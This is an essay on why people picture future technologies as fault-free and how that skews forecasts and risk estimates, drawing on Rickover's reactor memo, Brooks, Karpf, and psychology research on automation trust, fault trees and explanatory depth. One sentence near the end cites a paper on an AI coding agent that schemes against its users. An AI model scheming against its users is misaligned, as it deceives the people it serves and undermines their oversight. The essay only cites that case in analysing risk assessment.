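# Why future technologies are imagined without faults, and how this biases estimates of risk

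## What is left out when a future technology is imagined

Engineers, investors, officials and novelists all have to reason about machines that nobody has built. They usually begin with a function, such as a car that drives itself or a reactor that fits on a lorry. Real machines also break, need fuel and repair, and cope badly with conditions their designers did not foresee, and some things are impossible for any machine, however well built. People tend to leave all this out when they picture a machine that doesn't exist yet. This distorts forecasts of dates and budgets, and also estimates of danger, because people have to imagine a future machine before they can fear it.

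### Rickover's two reactors

Hyman Rickover gave the classic description of the habit of imagining technology without faults in a memo of 5 June 1953, when he headed the naval reactors branch of the US Atomic Energy Commission. Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* reprints the central passage, which compares an "academic" reactor with a "practical" one. The academic reactor is simple, small, cheap, light and very quick to build. It suits many purposes and needs little development because it can use off-the-shelf parts. The practical reactor is large, heavy, complicated, very expensive and behind schedule. It requires "an immense amount of development on apparently trivial items", corrosion in particular.

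Rickover's academic reactor is still being studied, while his practical one is under construction, and this difference accounts for most of the others he lists. A designer working on paper has to specify only what the reactor needs to function. Corrosion appears only after real coolant has run over real steel for months. The designer can also erase a mistake on paper, whereas the builder, as Rickover put it, wears the mistake around his neck. The academic reactor's traits therefore reflect its stage of development, since almost any reactor seems simple and cheap before anyone has to build it.

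Rickover also said that people working on academic reactors have the time and inclination to write reports and give talks, and that they speak confidently because they do not know what difficulties await them. People working on practical reactors, he said, "speak less and worry more". Even if nobody lies, an official who listens to everyone willing to talk will therefore hear too much from the academic group.

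Sceptics now quote the memo mostly against small advanced reactors and in favour of large water-cooled plants. A writer in Breakthrough Journal objects that the small advanced reactors are now the ones under construction in the United States, including two Kairos Hermes units in Tennessee and TerraPower's Natrium plant in Wyoming. Several are late, and all will be expensive because each is the first of its type. Meanwhile, some people claim that the next AP1000, a large design with two finished units in Georgia, might cost 30 per cent less. Two utilities, Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority, project that it will cost more, and the writer doubts that work will start before 2030 anywhere except at an abandoned site in South Carolina. This is a good objection to how people use the memo, but it supports the memo itself, because the small reactors became late and expensive once construction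 began, and the claims of a cheaper AP1000 came when nobody was building one.

Events in the summer of 2026 tested one entry in the academic list, speed. The US government wanted three new reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July, and four did. The company Aalo Atomics brought the fourth to criticality less than eight months after breaking ground (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) said that many sceptics had thought such a result out of reach, and the sceptics were wrong about that. But Aalo ran its test at zero power, at which a core gives off almost no heat. The test therefore put little strain on the coolant, pumps and steel, where Rickover's trivial items lie. The company plans to generate 10 megawatts of electricity with a second reactor in 2027. *Trump DOE hits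 its target on small nuclear reactors* (Acharya and Tamborrino, 2026) cites experts who think it could still take years for such reactors to supply a meaningful amount of power.

### Newton and the iPhone

Rickover could say what the paper designers had forgotten because he was building reactors himself. Nobody has that kind of experience with technology far beyond what is known. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this argument in his 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*. He starts with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's saying that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, then asks the reader to imagine bringing Isaac Newton forward from the seventeenth century and handing him an iPhone. The phone glows in the dark, plays church music that Newton would know, and shows him the pages of his own *Principia*.

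Newton understood light and motion better than anyone of his time, but that knowledge would not help him work out what the phone cannot do. He lived long before there was a science of electricity, so he might expect the phone to work forever, as a prism does, and never guess that it needs charging. He might also think that if it can give light without fire, perhaps it can turn lead into gold, which he badly wanted to do as an alchemist.

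Brooks argues that when a technology is far enough from anything we understand, we do not know its limits. A speaker can then answer every objection by saying the machine has one more power, so no observation counts against the claim. Brooks calls this "a faith-based argument, not a scientific argument" (quoted in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023, *AI Risk Skepticism*).

An imagined technology has no specialists to ask about its limits, because nobody has ever repaired one. Ordinary ignorance of an existing technology is a milder problem, because a layperson who wants to know what a lift can carry can ask a lift engineer. Rehak (2023), in *The Language Labyrinth*, notes that in some of Clarke's stories people happily use devices that nobody understands, while in our own society each technology has its specialists, even though everyone else is a layperson.

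Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote Brooks in order to disagree. They compare critics who list the mistakes of present AI to someone who cites the defects of a dumbwaiter, a small hoist that carries dishes between floors, as proof that high-speed skyscraper elevators are impossible. The comparison works against a claim of impossibility, but it does not show how the skyscraper elevator will behave. Real ones stall, need inspection and keep people waiting. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also invite doubters to prove that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could never arise. Nobody can prove that about a machine with no specification, which is the difficulty Brooks was describing.

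Dismissals of new technology can be just as hard to refute. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli is said to have called a young colleague's paper "not even wrong". In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans applies the phrase to how people both dismiss and defend technology. "It will never amount to anything", for example, includes no date or test. A claim on either side becomes testable once its author names a task, the conditions, a date and a tolerable rate of error.

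### Harm from machines that work and from machines that do not

In *Two Failure Modes of Emerging Technologies*, written in spring 2023, David Karpf asks people to distinguish worries about a new technology's success from worries about its failure. Apple's AirTags are small trackers for finding lost keys, and stalkers began dropping them into women's bags. The tags did what Apple designed them to do, and they caused harm because they did it well and many people could afford one. Theranos, by contrast, endangered its customers by selling blood tests run on machines that did not work.

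Karpf once had a student who wanted to show that Palantir, a company that sells data analysis to armies and police forces, was evil. The student believed both that its software helped drones find their targets and that the software worked badly. Karpf kept pressing him to say which was his complaint. If the software works, the argument is about whether anyone should use it to find targets at all, and the company can reply that precise strikes are better than careless ones. If it does not work, the argument is about error rates, and the remedies are audits, open data and a rule that the new system must make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces. Both complaints can be true of one product, because software can work well enough for an army to buy it and still pick out the wrong man, but they need different evidence.

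Karpf thinks people neglect harm from failure because they assume that today's technical problems are temporary. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a similar neglect in the discussion of AI systems already in use in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. They write that these systems often do not work, but that scholars, journalists and policymakers tend to debate whether a system is ethical without asking whether it works.

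Some of Karpf's evidence is out of date. He asked Google's chatbot Bard to summarise a book he had written, and it invented a different book by a different author. Bard's mistake in early 2023 is a poor guide to how later models perform. Karpf also concludes that future technologies "suffer from all the same shortcomings as the technologies we have today", which is too strong, since engineers do fix particular faults. It is safer to claim that a new technology will have some shortcomings, including some that nobody has yet thought to list.

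### Terms

Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* describes a trip he took in August 2026 in a driverless car from Waymo, which is licensed to operate about 4,000 of them in San Francisco. According to the app, the car would take him to his house, but it left him somewhere else after he had spent more than twenty minutes on a call to customer support.

The *idealised capability* of a technology is what it could do if every part worked as imagined. For the taxi, that means carrying any passenger to any address. The *realised capability* is what the built system does in use, with its faults, costs and limits. That evening, the taxi drove a man through a city with nobody at the wheel and stopped in the wrong place. The *shortfall* is the gap between the two at a given date, and it changes over time. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German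 motorway in 1987, when no member of the public could hail one.

*Reliability* is the probability that a system completes a stated task under stated conditions. A taxi might be very reliable at avoiding collisions in dry weather and much less reliable at finding a particular front door, so a single figure for the taxi as a whole means little. Estimating its reliability at either task requires a count over many rides, so one bad ride is not enough.

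Suppose a police planner worries that burglars will send stolen goods across town in driverless taxis, with no driver to act as a witness. The planner's *threat model* is a description of who or what could cause harm, by what means and with what abilities. The planner might start with an idealised taxi, then reduce its assumed capability to allow for wrong stops, closed roads and cancelled bookings. This reduction, made before estimating the risk, is a *capability discount*. To decide how large it should be, the planner needs a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their outcomes to inform a forecast. Records of ordinary taxi rides might serve.

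The planner could also skip all this and assume the burglars have every ability that nobody has ruled out. This *worst-case assumption* is sometimes a wise way to plan, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a forecast.

### Faults, costs and limits of principle

Someone imagining a future technology may leave out its faults, its costs or its fundamental limits. Which of these is left out matters because further work affects each differently.

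A fault is a failure to do what the designer intended, like a corroded pipe or the taxi's wrong stop. Engineers can remove faults once they have found them. But even a machine without faults uses up money, energy, time or human attention. Newton's phone needs charging although nothing is wrong with it. These requirements often shrink, but they do not reach zero, and they matter most when a technology has to spread. Brooks holds that a first working version, with a few dozen happy customers, is orders of magnitude easier than mass deployment, partly because mass deployment requires building supply chains and customer support. The companies he mentions that formed to commercialise Hyperloop, a plan to send passengers through tubes in fast-moving pods, have all shut down.

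No engineering can remove a limit of principle. There are fewer such limits than sceptics tend to think. Predictions that no machine will ever do a particular thing have often been wrong, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) offers only two as safe bets for every machine, however intelligent. No machine will break the laws of physics, and no machine will compute what is uncomputable. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is deciding, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. The paper treats the two limits as logically equivalent, given contemporary physics.

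Physics allows even turning lead into gold, as Newton and other alchemists hoped to do. No phone will ever do it, but physicists have done it with particle accelerators, in minute amounts and at a prohibitive cost.

A critic who mistakes a present fault for a limit of principle will say it can never be fixed, and may be proved wrong within a few years. Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake and wait for a repair that is impossible. Brooks complains of people who sincerely promise things that fundamental physics forbids. Most disputes about future machines, though, concern faults and costs. Rickover's practical reactor was late, heavy, expensive and corroded, but no law of nature ruled it out.

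### Feared machines

People can leave out a future technology's faults whether they welcome the technology or fear it. The optimism psychologists have measured in experiments is a belief that a device will work, and a person can believe that and still dread the device. Karpf's examples are warnings, such as a *New York Times* article in which Yuval Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that by 2028 humans might no longer run the US presidential race. Karpf objects that such warnings take the product's powers for granted and so help to advertise it.

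In *The Future Will Need Us to Reboot It*, the software tester James Bach (2007) discusses the Singularity, the idea that accelerating progress will produce AI that surpasses human intelligence. He found it interesting and chilling, and "conceived by people who aren't testers". Testers find out how products fail for a living, so they notice a story in which nothing fails. By Bach's account, the people who conceived the Singularity had no professional habit of looking for faults. This does not refute the idea, since a machine can have many faults and still do enormous harm.

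*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) begins with advice from Joe Dyer, a former chief test pilot of the US Navy, that nothing is ever as good or as bad as it first seems. Analysts commonly calculate risk as the probability of a harm times its size, and ignoring a technology's faults can make that estimate too high or too low. The estimate will be too high if it assumes that an attacker's tools never fail, and too low if it assumes the same of an alarm or off-switch. It will also be too low if it leaves out the harm a machine can cause by failing, as happened to the customers of Theranos. A police planner who assumes that a taxi used by burglars will work perfectly may well assume the same of the department's own tracking software, and there is no reason to expect the two mistakes to cancel out.

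## Why people expect unfamiliar technology to work

Psychologists have rarely directly studied people's tendency to imagine machines without faults. They have studied several habits of mind that could produce it, mostly for other reasons and mostly with students. People may associate technology with success, or assume that a machine is perfect until they see it fail. They may think about what distant things are for and forget how they work. They may also overlook causes of failure that nobody has listed, and overrate their own understanding of how machines work. The strength of the evidence for these five explanations varies widely, and a recent, very large test found little support for one of the best known.

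### The technology effect

*The Technology Effect* (Clark, Robert and Hampton, 2016) proposes that people learn to associate technology with success because they mostly hear about the successes. Failed products get less attention because they usually don't change daily life, as successful ones can, and the companies that made them have little reason to discuss them. After years of this, the mere mention of technology may lead people to expect a good result.

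In a test of this idea, 63 undergraduates made six investment decisions. In each, they divided an imaginary $100,000 between a certificate of deposit that paid a guaranteed 5 per cent a year and a stock with an expected return of 6.5 per cent. They knew each stock only by its industry. Three stocks came from industries that other students had rated as high technology, such as nanotechnology and quantum cryptography, and three came from industries such as insurance and restaurants. All the stocks had equivalent odds, so the industry should have made no difference. On average, the students put 43.2 per cent of their money into the technology stocks and 38.7 per cent into the others.

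This gap of about 4.6 percentage points is small compared with the differences between students, whose allocations had a standard deviation of roughly 20 points. Most of it came from the half of the students who saw graphs of steeply rising past prices. They put 46.1 per cent into technology and 38.4 per cent into other stocks. Students who saw flatter graphs put in 40.5 and 38.9 per cent, so the word "nanotechnology" had little effect without another sign of success.

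The students were certainly inconsistent, but their inconsistency does not show that they were too optimistic. The stocks had a higher expected return than the deposit, so a student who cared only about the average return would have put everything into stocks every time. The technology allocations were closer to that than the others were.

Clark and colleagues found a larger effect when 84 other students divided a sum among ten industries, five of them high technology. The students gave technology 60 per cent, half a standard deviation more than the 50 per cent it would have received in an even split. But it isn't clearly a mistake to think that nanotechnology has more room to grow than textiles. The researchers had checked that their technology and non-technology industries earned almost the same return in the previous year, 8.15 and 8.04 per cent, but a single year's return is weak evidence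 of long-term prospects.

Their next experiment focused on unfamiliar technology. In it, 143 students imagined working for a mining company and requested some amount of thorium, a metal, from a supply they shared with four other people. If the five requests added up to more than the supply, nobody would get anything. Otherwise, each person would receive sweets in proportion to their request. A large request therefore suggested confidence that the supply would be large.

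The students knew that there was either a 20 or a 50 per cent chance of extra thorium. Some read that the extra depended on progress in swarm robotics, which students in a pilot study had found unfamiliar. Others read that it depended on solar technology, or simply on random variation in mining. The average requests, in units of thorium, were:

| Source of the extra thorium | 20 per cent chance | 50 per cent chance |
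|---|---|---|
| Swarm robotics | 14.6 | 25.7 |
| Solar technology | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| Random variation | 17.2 | 17.4 |

Of the six groups, students who thought that swarm robots had an even chance of helping asked for by far the most. When the chance was 20 per cent, the swarm robotics group asked for the least. Averaged over both levels, students asked for 20.1 units with swarm robotics and 16.7 with solar technology. Clark and colleagues call this difference significant, but their test statistic corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.10. The difference passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only in a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility of a difference in the other direction. There is somewhat better evidence that the effect of unfamiliarity depends on the stated odds. Students asked for about as much with solar technology as with random variation, so familiar technology had no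 detectable effect.

The pilot study makes the result harder to interpret. When 33 students rated the future success of various technologies out of five, they gave solar technology 4.6 and swarm robotics 2.4. Clark and colleagues correctly point out that this difference should have worked against their hypothesis. But it also means that students who were asked directly did not expect the unfamiliar technology to do especially well. Optimism about it appeared only indirectly, in how much thorium another group of students requested.

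Finally, Clark and colleagues used implicit association tests, which measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Sorting was faster when technology shared a category with success than when it shared one with failure for 58 of the 60 students who sorted industry names and 49 of the 53 who sorted product names. The average effects were 0.68 and 0.53 on the test's standardised scale, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large.

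These results are the strongest in the paper but the least like forecasts. The technological products included lasers, wifi and satellites, and the other products included soap, shoes and bricks. A student may find it easier to pair "triumph" with a laser than with a brick simply because lasers are more exciting. Lasers and wifi also already work, so a student could quickly associate them with success and still have cautious expectations of a machine that nobody has built.

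### High expectations before the first error

People who expect machines to succeed should be surprised when one fails. Researchers who study automation call this pattern the *perfect automation schema*. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues describe two parts to it: people begin with high expectations of an automated system, and they are slow to forgive it after it fails. The usual explanation is that people already know their colleagues make mistakes, so one more barely changes their opinion of them, but a single error disproves the belief that a machine is perfect.

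Much of the early evidence came from Cameron University in Oklahoma, where nearly 275 students took part in three experiments on searching for targets in pictures. In questionnaires, they favoured an automated aid over a human one, but in the task they were more likely to neglect the automated aid. The researchers proposed the schema to explain this mismatch. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) then reported that students who saw an aid make errors came to distrust even a reliable one. Learning why the aid might err restored their trust, even when the aid did not deserve it.

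If the schema is real, people would keep their high expectations of imagined technology. They lower those expectations only after they see an error, and nobody can see an unbuilt machine make one.

But later experiments cast doubt on the high expectations themselves. In 2020 and 2021, more than 800 people took part online, assessing either loan applications, simulated X-rays or containers at an imaginary chemical plant. Each participant received advice from a supposed AI, a conventional decision-support system or an experienced colleague, and was told that the adviser was more than 90 per cent reliable. In all three tasks, people trusted the human adviser most. In the X-ray task, average trust was 82.6 out of 100 for the human and 65.7 for the AI. Participants in that task thought their adviser was about 77 per cent reliable, although at least nine of its ten recommendations had been correct.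 When the adviser made one obvious error, people were no less forgiving of a machine than of a human.

Part of the disagreement may depend on which human the machine is compared with. Earlier experimenters had not usually presented the human adviser as an expert. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, therefore compared a human expert, a human novice and an AI as advisers on an X-ray task. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell after errors and recovered when the advice improved, but forgiveness did not differ between the advisers. Rieger and colleagues concluded that people have an imperfect automation schema.

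The schema is also hard to measure. Gibson and colleagues note that an earlier questionnaire had poor internal consistency, meaning that people's answers to questions about the same attitude did not agree well. They wrote a more consistent questionnaire, but it predicted whether people would trust or use a system only about as well as the old one.

More recent evidence again suggests high trust in machines. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated advisers based on large language models as more reliable, likeable and persuasive than human advisers. The models were giving false answers, as the experimenters had instructed. This does not overturn the X-ray results, because a chatbot that argues its case is very different from a coloured recommendation on a screen. But people's expectations change so much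 with the product and the human alternative that one fixed schema seems unlikely.

### Distance and abstraction

According to *construal level theory*, people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, happen to someone unlike themselves, or are unlikely to happen. A wedding guest thinks about love and celebration a year ahead, but by the day before is thinking about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

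According to construal level theory, people judging a distant event give more weight to its desirability (how good the result would be) and less to its feasibility (how hard the result is to achieve). This would explain why they overlook faults, since corrosion, repair and delay are all matters of feasibility. For example, people would associate a reactor planned for 2050 with clean electricity, but would think more about its valves if it were due to start on Monday.

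*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, published by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues in 2026, reports a severe test of the basic claim about abstraction. Researchers at 78 laboratories ran experiments with 11,775 participants in 27 countries and regions. One experiment repeated a 1998 study of distance in time by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who developed the theory. Participants imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, then chose between two descriptions of each. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house".

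The researchers compared the results using *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the new experiment, people who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The difference is 0.32 and the standard deviation was about 4, so *d* = 0.08. In the 1998 study, which had only 32 participants, *d* was 0.92.

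If one person is picked at random from each group and scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means that the person who imagined next year will have the more abstract score about 74 per cent of the time. With a d of 0.08, the figure is about 52 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the new result, from 0.003 to 0.16, only just excludes zero.

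An unbuilt machine is hypothetical as well as distant, so the experiment on likelihood is also relevant. Participants imagined helping a friend move house if the friend got a new job, and the chance of getting the job was either 5 or 95 per cent. The effect of likelihood on abstraction was d = 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Spatial distance had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original study. Social distance had an effect of 0.27 in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but this disappeared when Calderon and colleagues accounted for the abstract descriptions also sounding more pleasant.

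Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They objected that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that the instructions about distance were weak or confusing. They found an effect of distance in time both when they reanalysed some of the data and when they ran a new replication.

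Some of these objections are convincing. For example, to check whether distances felt different, Calderon and colleagues asked each participant about the instructions from an experiment they had not taken part in. Inattention is a less convincing explanation for the small effect of time. About a fifth of the people in the time experiment failed a question about their instructions, but the estimate remained 0.08 without them, although its interval then included zero. Allowing for the pleasantness of the descriptions raised the estimate only to 0.12. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, and argues against treating one replication as a verdict of success or failure.

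*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports another bad result. Researchers repeated 20 published studies, chosen at random from a larger set, with samples two and a half times the original size, and 19 failed to replicate.

These findings do not settle whether people neglect feasibility when they think about the distant future, because Calderon and colleagues left out studies in which people rated feasibility and desirability. They did not count these ratings as a direct measure of abstraction. But if distance hardly makes people think more abstractly, abstraction is a poor explanation for any such neglect.

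### Missing branches

Engineers often use a diagram called a *fault tree* to work out how a machine might fail. The failure goes at the top, and the possible causes branch out below it. Engineers can estimate the probability of each cause and use these estimates to calculate the probability of the failure, but the result will be too low if the tree lacks an important branch.

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied whether people notice such gaps. They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

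Other participants saw a tree with three of the named branches missing. If they had noticed, they would have moved the missing failures into "all other problems". People with the full tree had assigned about 8 failures in 100 to that category. When the starting system, ignition and vandalism were missing, the figure should have risen to about 47, but participants put it at only 14. When the battery, fuel system and other engine problems were missing, it should have risen to about 61, but they put it at 23. Professional car mechanics also failed to allow for most of what was missing.

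The researchers also found that when they split one branch into two, people attributed more failures to the two halves together than to the undivided branch. How someone lays out a problem can thus change the estimate even when the car and its faults stay the same.

Later researchers have disputed why this happens. The simplest explanation is that people do not think of causes they cannot see on the page. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that some participants may instead reinterpret the remaining branches. If the ignition branch is missing, for instance, a person might count some ignition faults as engine problems. The small increase in "all other problems" would then be less of a mistake.

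Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested in 2005 that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. An equal share is about 14 per cent in a tree with seven branches and 25 per cent in a tree with four. If they are right, the figure for "all other problems" should rise somewhat whichever branches are removed, and it did rise somewhat. Forecasters face much the same problem under either explanation, because their estimates still depend on which causes someone happened to list.

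Of the five lines of research, this one bears most directly on the omission of faults. People overlooked missing faults even in cars, which often fail to start and which most adults know something about. With an unfamiliar machine, they would have fewer memories to help them notice a gap. Someone imagining a robot surgeon may have no fault tree at all, and may put everything that could go wrong into a vague category of "other problems". The experiment suggests that people will underestimate such a category, but it does not measure how large the error would be for a robot surgeon, since nobody knows all the ways it could fail.

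### Overrating one's own understanding

People also overlook faults because they know less about mechanisms than they think. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Participants rated how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets, cylinder locks and sewing machines on a scale from one to seven. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and later read an expert's explanation.

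Participants' ratings of what they had known at the start fell as the study went on. Many people had thought they understood a lock, then found they could not explain how the key opened it. A general tendency to overrate one's knowledge would not explain this, because the drop was much smaller or absent when people rated their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as baking biscuits. Ratings fell about as much for natural phenomena, such as tides, as they did for devices.

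In *The Science of Cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson found similar gaps in people's knowledge of bicycles. Many people drew or chose a bicycle that could not work, for example one with a chain around both wheels, which would prevent steering. They could recognise a bicycle and say what it was for, but did not know how its parts had to fit together.

A person needs to know how a device works to predict its faults. Someone who does not know that a cylinder lock contains small spring-loaded pins cannot work out that dirt might make the pins stick. That person may still feel sure they understand locks, and so see no reason to ask a locksmith. In Brooks's story, Newton had trouble with the iPhone partly because he lacked this kind of knowledge, although he would have known that he did not understand the phone.

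Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion of understanding to be strongest for devices with visible parts, probably because people mistake what they can see for what they know. This makes the finding hard to apply to future technology, because an imagined machine has no visible parts. People might be more modest about how well they understand such a machine, or a film or diagram might give them the same false confidence as a real device. The original experiments do not show which is more likely. Rozenblit and Keil also did not ask whether people thought the devices were reliable, which is a separate question, since someone with no idea how a lift works can still be right that it will reach the fourth floor.

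In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that after people tried to explain how a public policy would work, they claimed to understand it less and took more moderate positions on it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work with larger samples in 2021, people again said they understood less, but their positions did not become more moderate. By analogy, a forecaster who tries and fails to explain a future machine may admit to not understanding it, yet still expect it to work.

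### From the laboratory to estimates of risk

Fischhoff and colleagues' finding is the best supported of the five explanations for why people imagine technology without faults. The effect was large, appeared in professional mechanics as well as students, and directly concerns the causes of failure that people leave out. The illusion of explanatory depth is well established, but only for how people rate their own understanding. Its link to expectations about future machines is plausible but unproved. The technology effect may be real, but the investment and thorium results are too modest and too dependent on hints of success to explain much alone. The evidence on perfect automation conflicts, and construal level theory is now a weak basis for any explanation.

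If this ranking is right, people leave out faults mainly because they do not think of them, and less because they like technology. That would help explain why both warnings and advertisements leave out faults, since people who dread a machine are no better at listing its faults than people who want to buy it. Social position may also matter. In a pattern called the "certainty trough", people who are close to a technology but do not build it doubt it least.

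The participants in these experiments judged stocks, thorium supplies, X-rays, household tasks, cars and zips, not the probability of a catastrophe caused by a future technology. The researchers also did not test whether a fuller list of the technology's faults would change such an estimate. Professional risk analysts have more time than students in a laboratory, and they can check one another's lists. The mechanics' results are a reason to doubt that expertise alone would protect analysts from these habits, but nobody has measured how much the habits distort their estimates.

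## How distance, promises and conditional arguments hide faults

A forecaster can leave out a machine's faults even when the engineers who built it know them well. The forecaster usually works elsewhere and learns about the machine from reports, sales material and other people's arguments, any of which may omit the faults.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how the United States developed guidance systems for its nuclear missiles and how people came to believe the figures for their accuracy. The book won a prize from the Society for Social Studies of Science (Chaudhury 2019, *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*).

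*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work that produces knowledge about it. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who design and test the system. It falls to its lowest point, the *certainty trough*, among people who are committed to the technology and use the test results but do not produce them, such as an official who plans around a missile. It is highest among people who are hostile to the institutions behind the technology or prefer a rival technology.

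Military planners wanted missiles accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles in their silos. They usually expressed accuracy as a single distance, the radius of the circle in which half the warheads should land. But nobody could measure this distance under wartime conditions. American test missiles flew from California to the Marshall Islands, whereas in a war they would have flown over the Arctic, where gravity differs slightly. Engineers had to calculate the effect of this difference and knew how much the final figure depended on such calculations, but planners who received only the figure had no reason to think about the effect of gravity.

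Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964, was at the far end of the curve. He had long been sceptical of missiles, wanted more spending on bombers, and made the missiles' supposed accuracy a campaign issue. The guidance engineers had doubts too, but Goldwater's did not depend on knowing how a guidance system worked.

MacKenzie's curve is schematic, with no units or data points, so nobody can use it to calculate how much more certain an official is than an engineer. A blog post on the missile study, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), adds that the horizontal axis mixes closeness to the technical work with politics, such as which branch of the military someone belongs to or whether they are running for president. An air force officer who flies bombers might know more about missile tests than a senator who votes for missiles, but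 would be further along the axis.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found further problems when she studied climate modellers. The producers of knowledge were hard to separate from its users, because people at many sites contribute to a climate model. The modellers were also sometimes worse than some users at seeing their own models' shortcomings. People who build a system have a chance to learn its faults, but some become too attached to it to notice them.

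Time matters as well as distance. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a paper on trust in AI among people making national security decisions, describes a common pattern in which expectations rise early, collapse when people see how a technology performs, and later settle near its actual performance. If so, an official may be in the certainty trough one year and out of it the next, without being any closer to the technology's development.

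MacKenzie did not draw the curve with threat modelers in mind, so where they usually fall on it is an inference. Many are probably in or near the trough, because they read test results and technical papers and watch demonstrations but seldom have to keep the system running. A security engineer who assesses a system after spending months repairing it is an exception.

People who are hostile to a technology may still be too sure that it will work. Goldwater's hostility to missiles gave him a reason to say that they would miss. But someone who warns that a machine will be dangerous because it is so capable has a reason to say that it will work reliably, since the warning is weaker if the machine keeps breaking down. Such a critic may be as sure that the machine works as the official who ordered it.

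A machine that does not exist yet has no builders who know its faults from working on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies the same method of assessing safety arguments to an AI coding agent that schemes against its users and to a future superintelligence. It concludes that the paths to harm are easier to list for the coding agent. People who work with coding agents can also point out mistakes in the list, which no one can yet do from experience for a superintelligence because none has been built.

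### Promises repeated as warnings

Outsiders often learn what a technology can do from its developers, who have reasons to describe it at its best. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the US government's genome research institute, described an imaginary medical appointment set in 2010, in which a 23-year-old takes a set of genetic tests and receives preventive drugs based on the results.

Collins did mention obstacles, but King, Whitaker and Jones (2011) point out in *Speculative Ethics* that these were ethical and practical, such as the misuse of genetic information and a shortage of trained staff. The main obstacle turned out to be scientific. The common genetic variants that researchers linked to diseases explained little of the inherited risk and were poor predictors of who would fall ill. Anyone who believed the promise would have had reason to worry about insurers exploiting accurate predictions,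 but not about doctors and patients relying on poor ones.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that feeds on this kind of exaggeration and adds to it. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) says it is mostly good that so many people now write about technology's problems, but he objects to critics who accept the seller's account of what a product can do and merely add frightening consequences. For example, a company says its software will transform every office, and the critic replies that it will put every office worker out of a job. Neither has asked whether the software works. Karpf makes much the same complaint about warnings that help to advertise a product.

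Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Doctorow mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps promoting to investors, meaning the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. A critic who warns the public that Meta can control minds is repeating Meta's sales pitch. If the advertising is much less effective than that, Meta may still be doing a different kind of harm, such as collecting a great deal of personal data for very little benefit or overcharging its advertisers.

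An older case is "grey goo". In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build things atom by atom, and that might also copy themselves until they had turned the world into goo. This scenario came to dominate how the public saw nanotechnology. By 2004 Drexler was complaining that the fear interfered with research, and he acknowledged that manufacturing on this scale did not need self-copying machines. By then the most fruitful research was on tiny particles for products such as textiles and cosmetics. King and colleagues think that grey goo probably took attention away from more useful questions, such as whether the particles were toxic. Drexler supplied both the promise and the warning, so this is not a pure case of criti-hype, but both rested on the same imagined machine.

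According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel also complained in a 2024 essay that academics who publicly condemn the harms of technology often go on to study the latest hyped products. Few people use these products yet, so they cannot be causing much of the harm.

However, a warning can be right whoever gains from it. For example, an arms manufacturer profits from saying that its bomb can destroy a city, but the claim may well be true. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2007) discusses the convention in science against *ad hominem* arguments, which attack the person making a claim instead of the claim. A critic breaks this convention by concluding that a warning is false because it can be traced back to a company's sales material.

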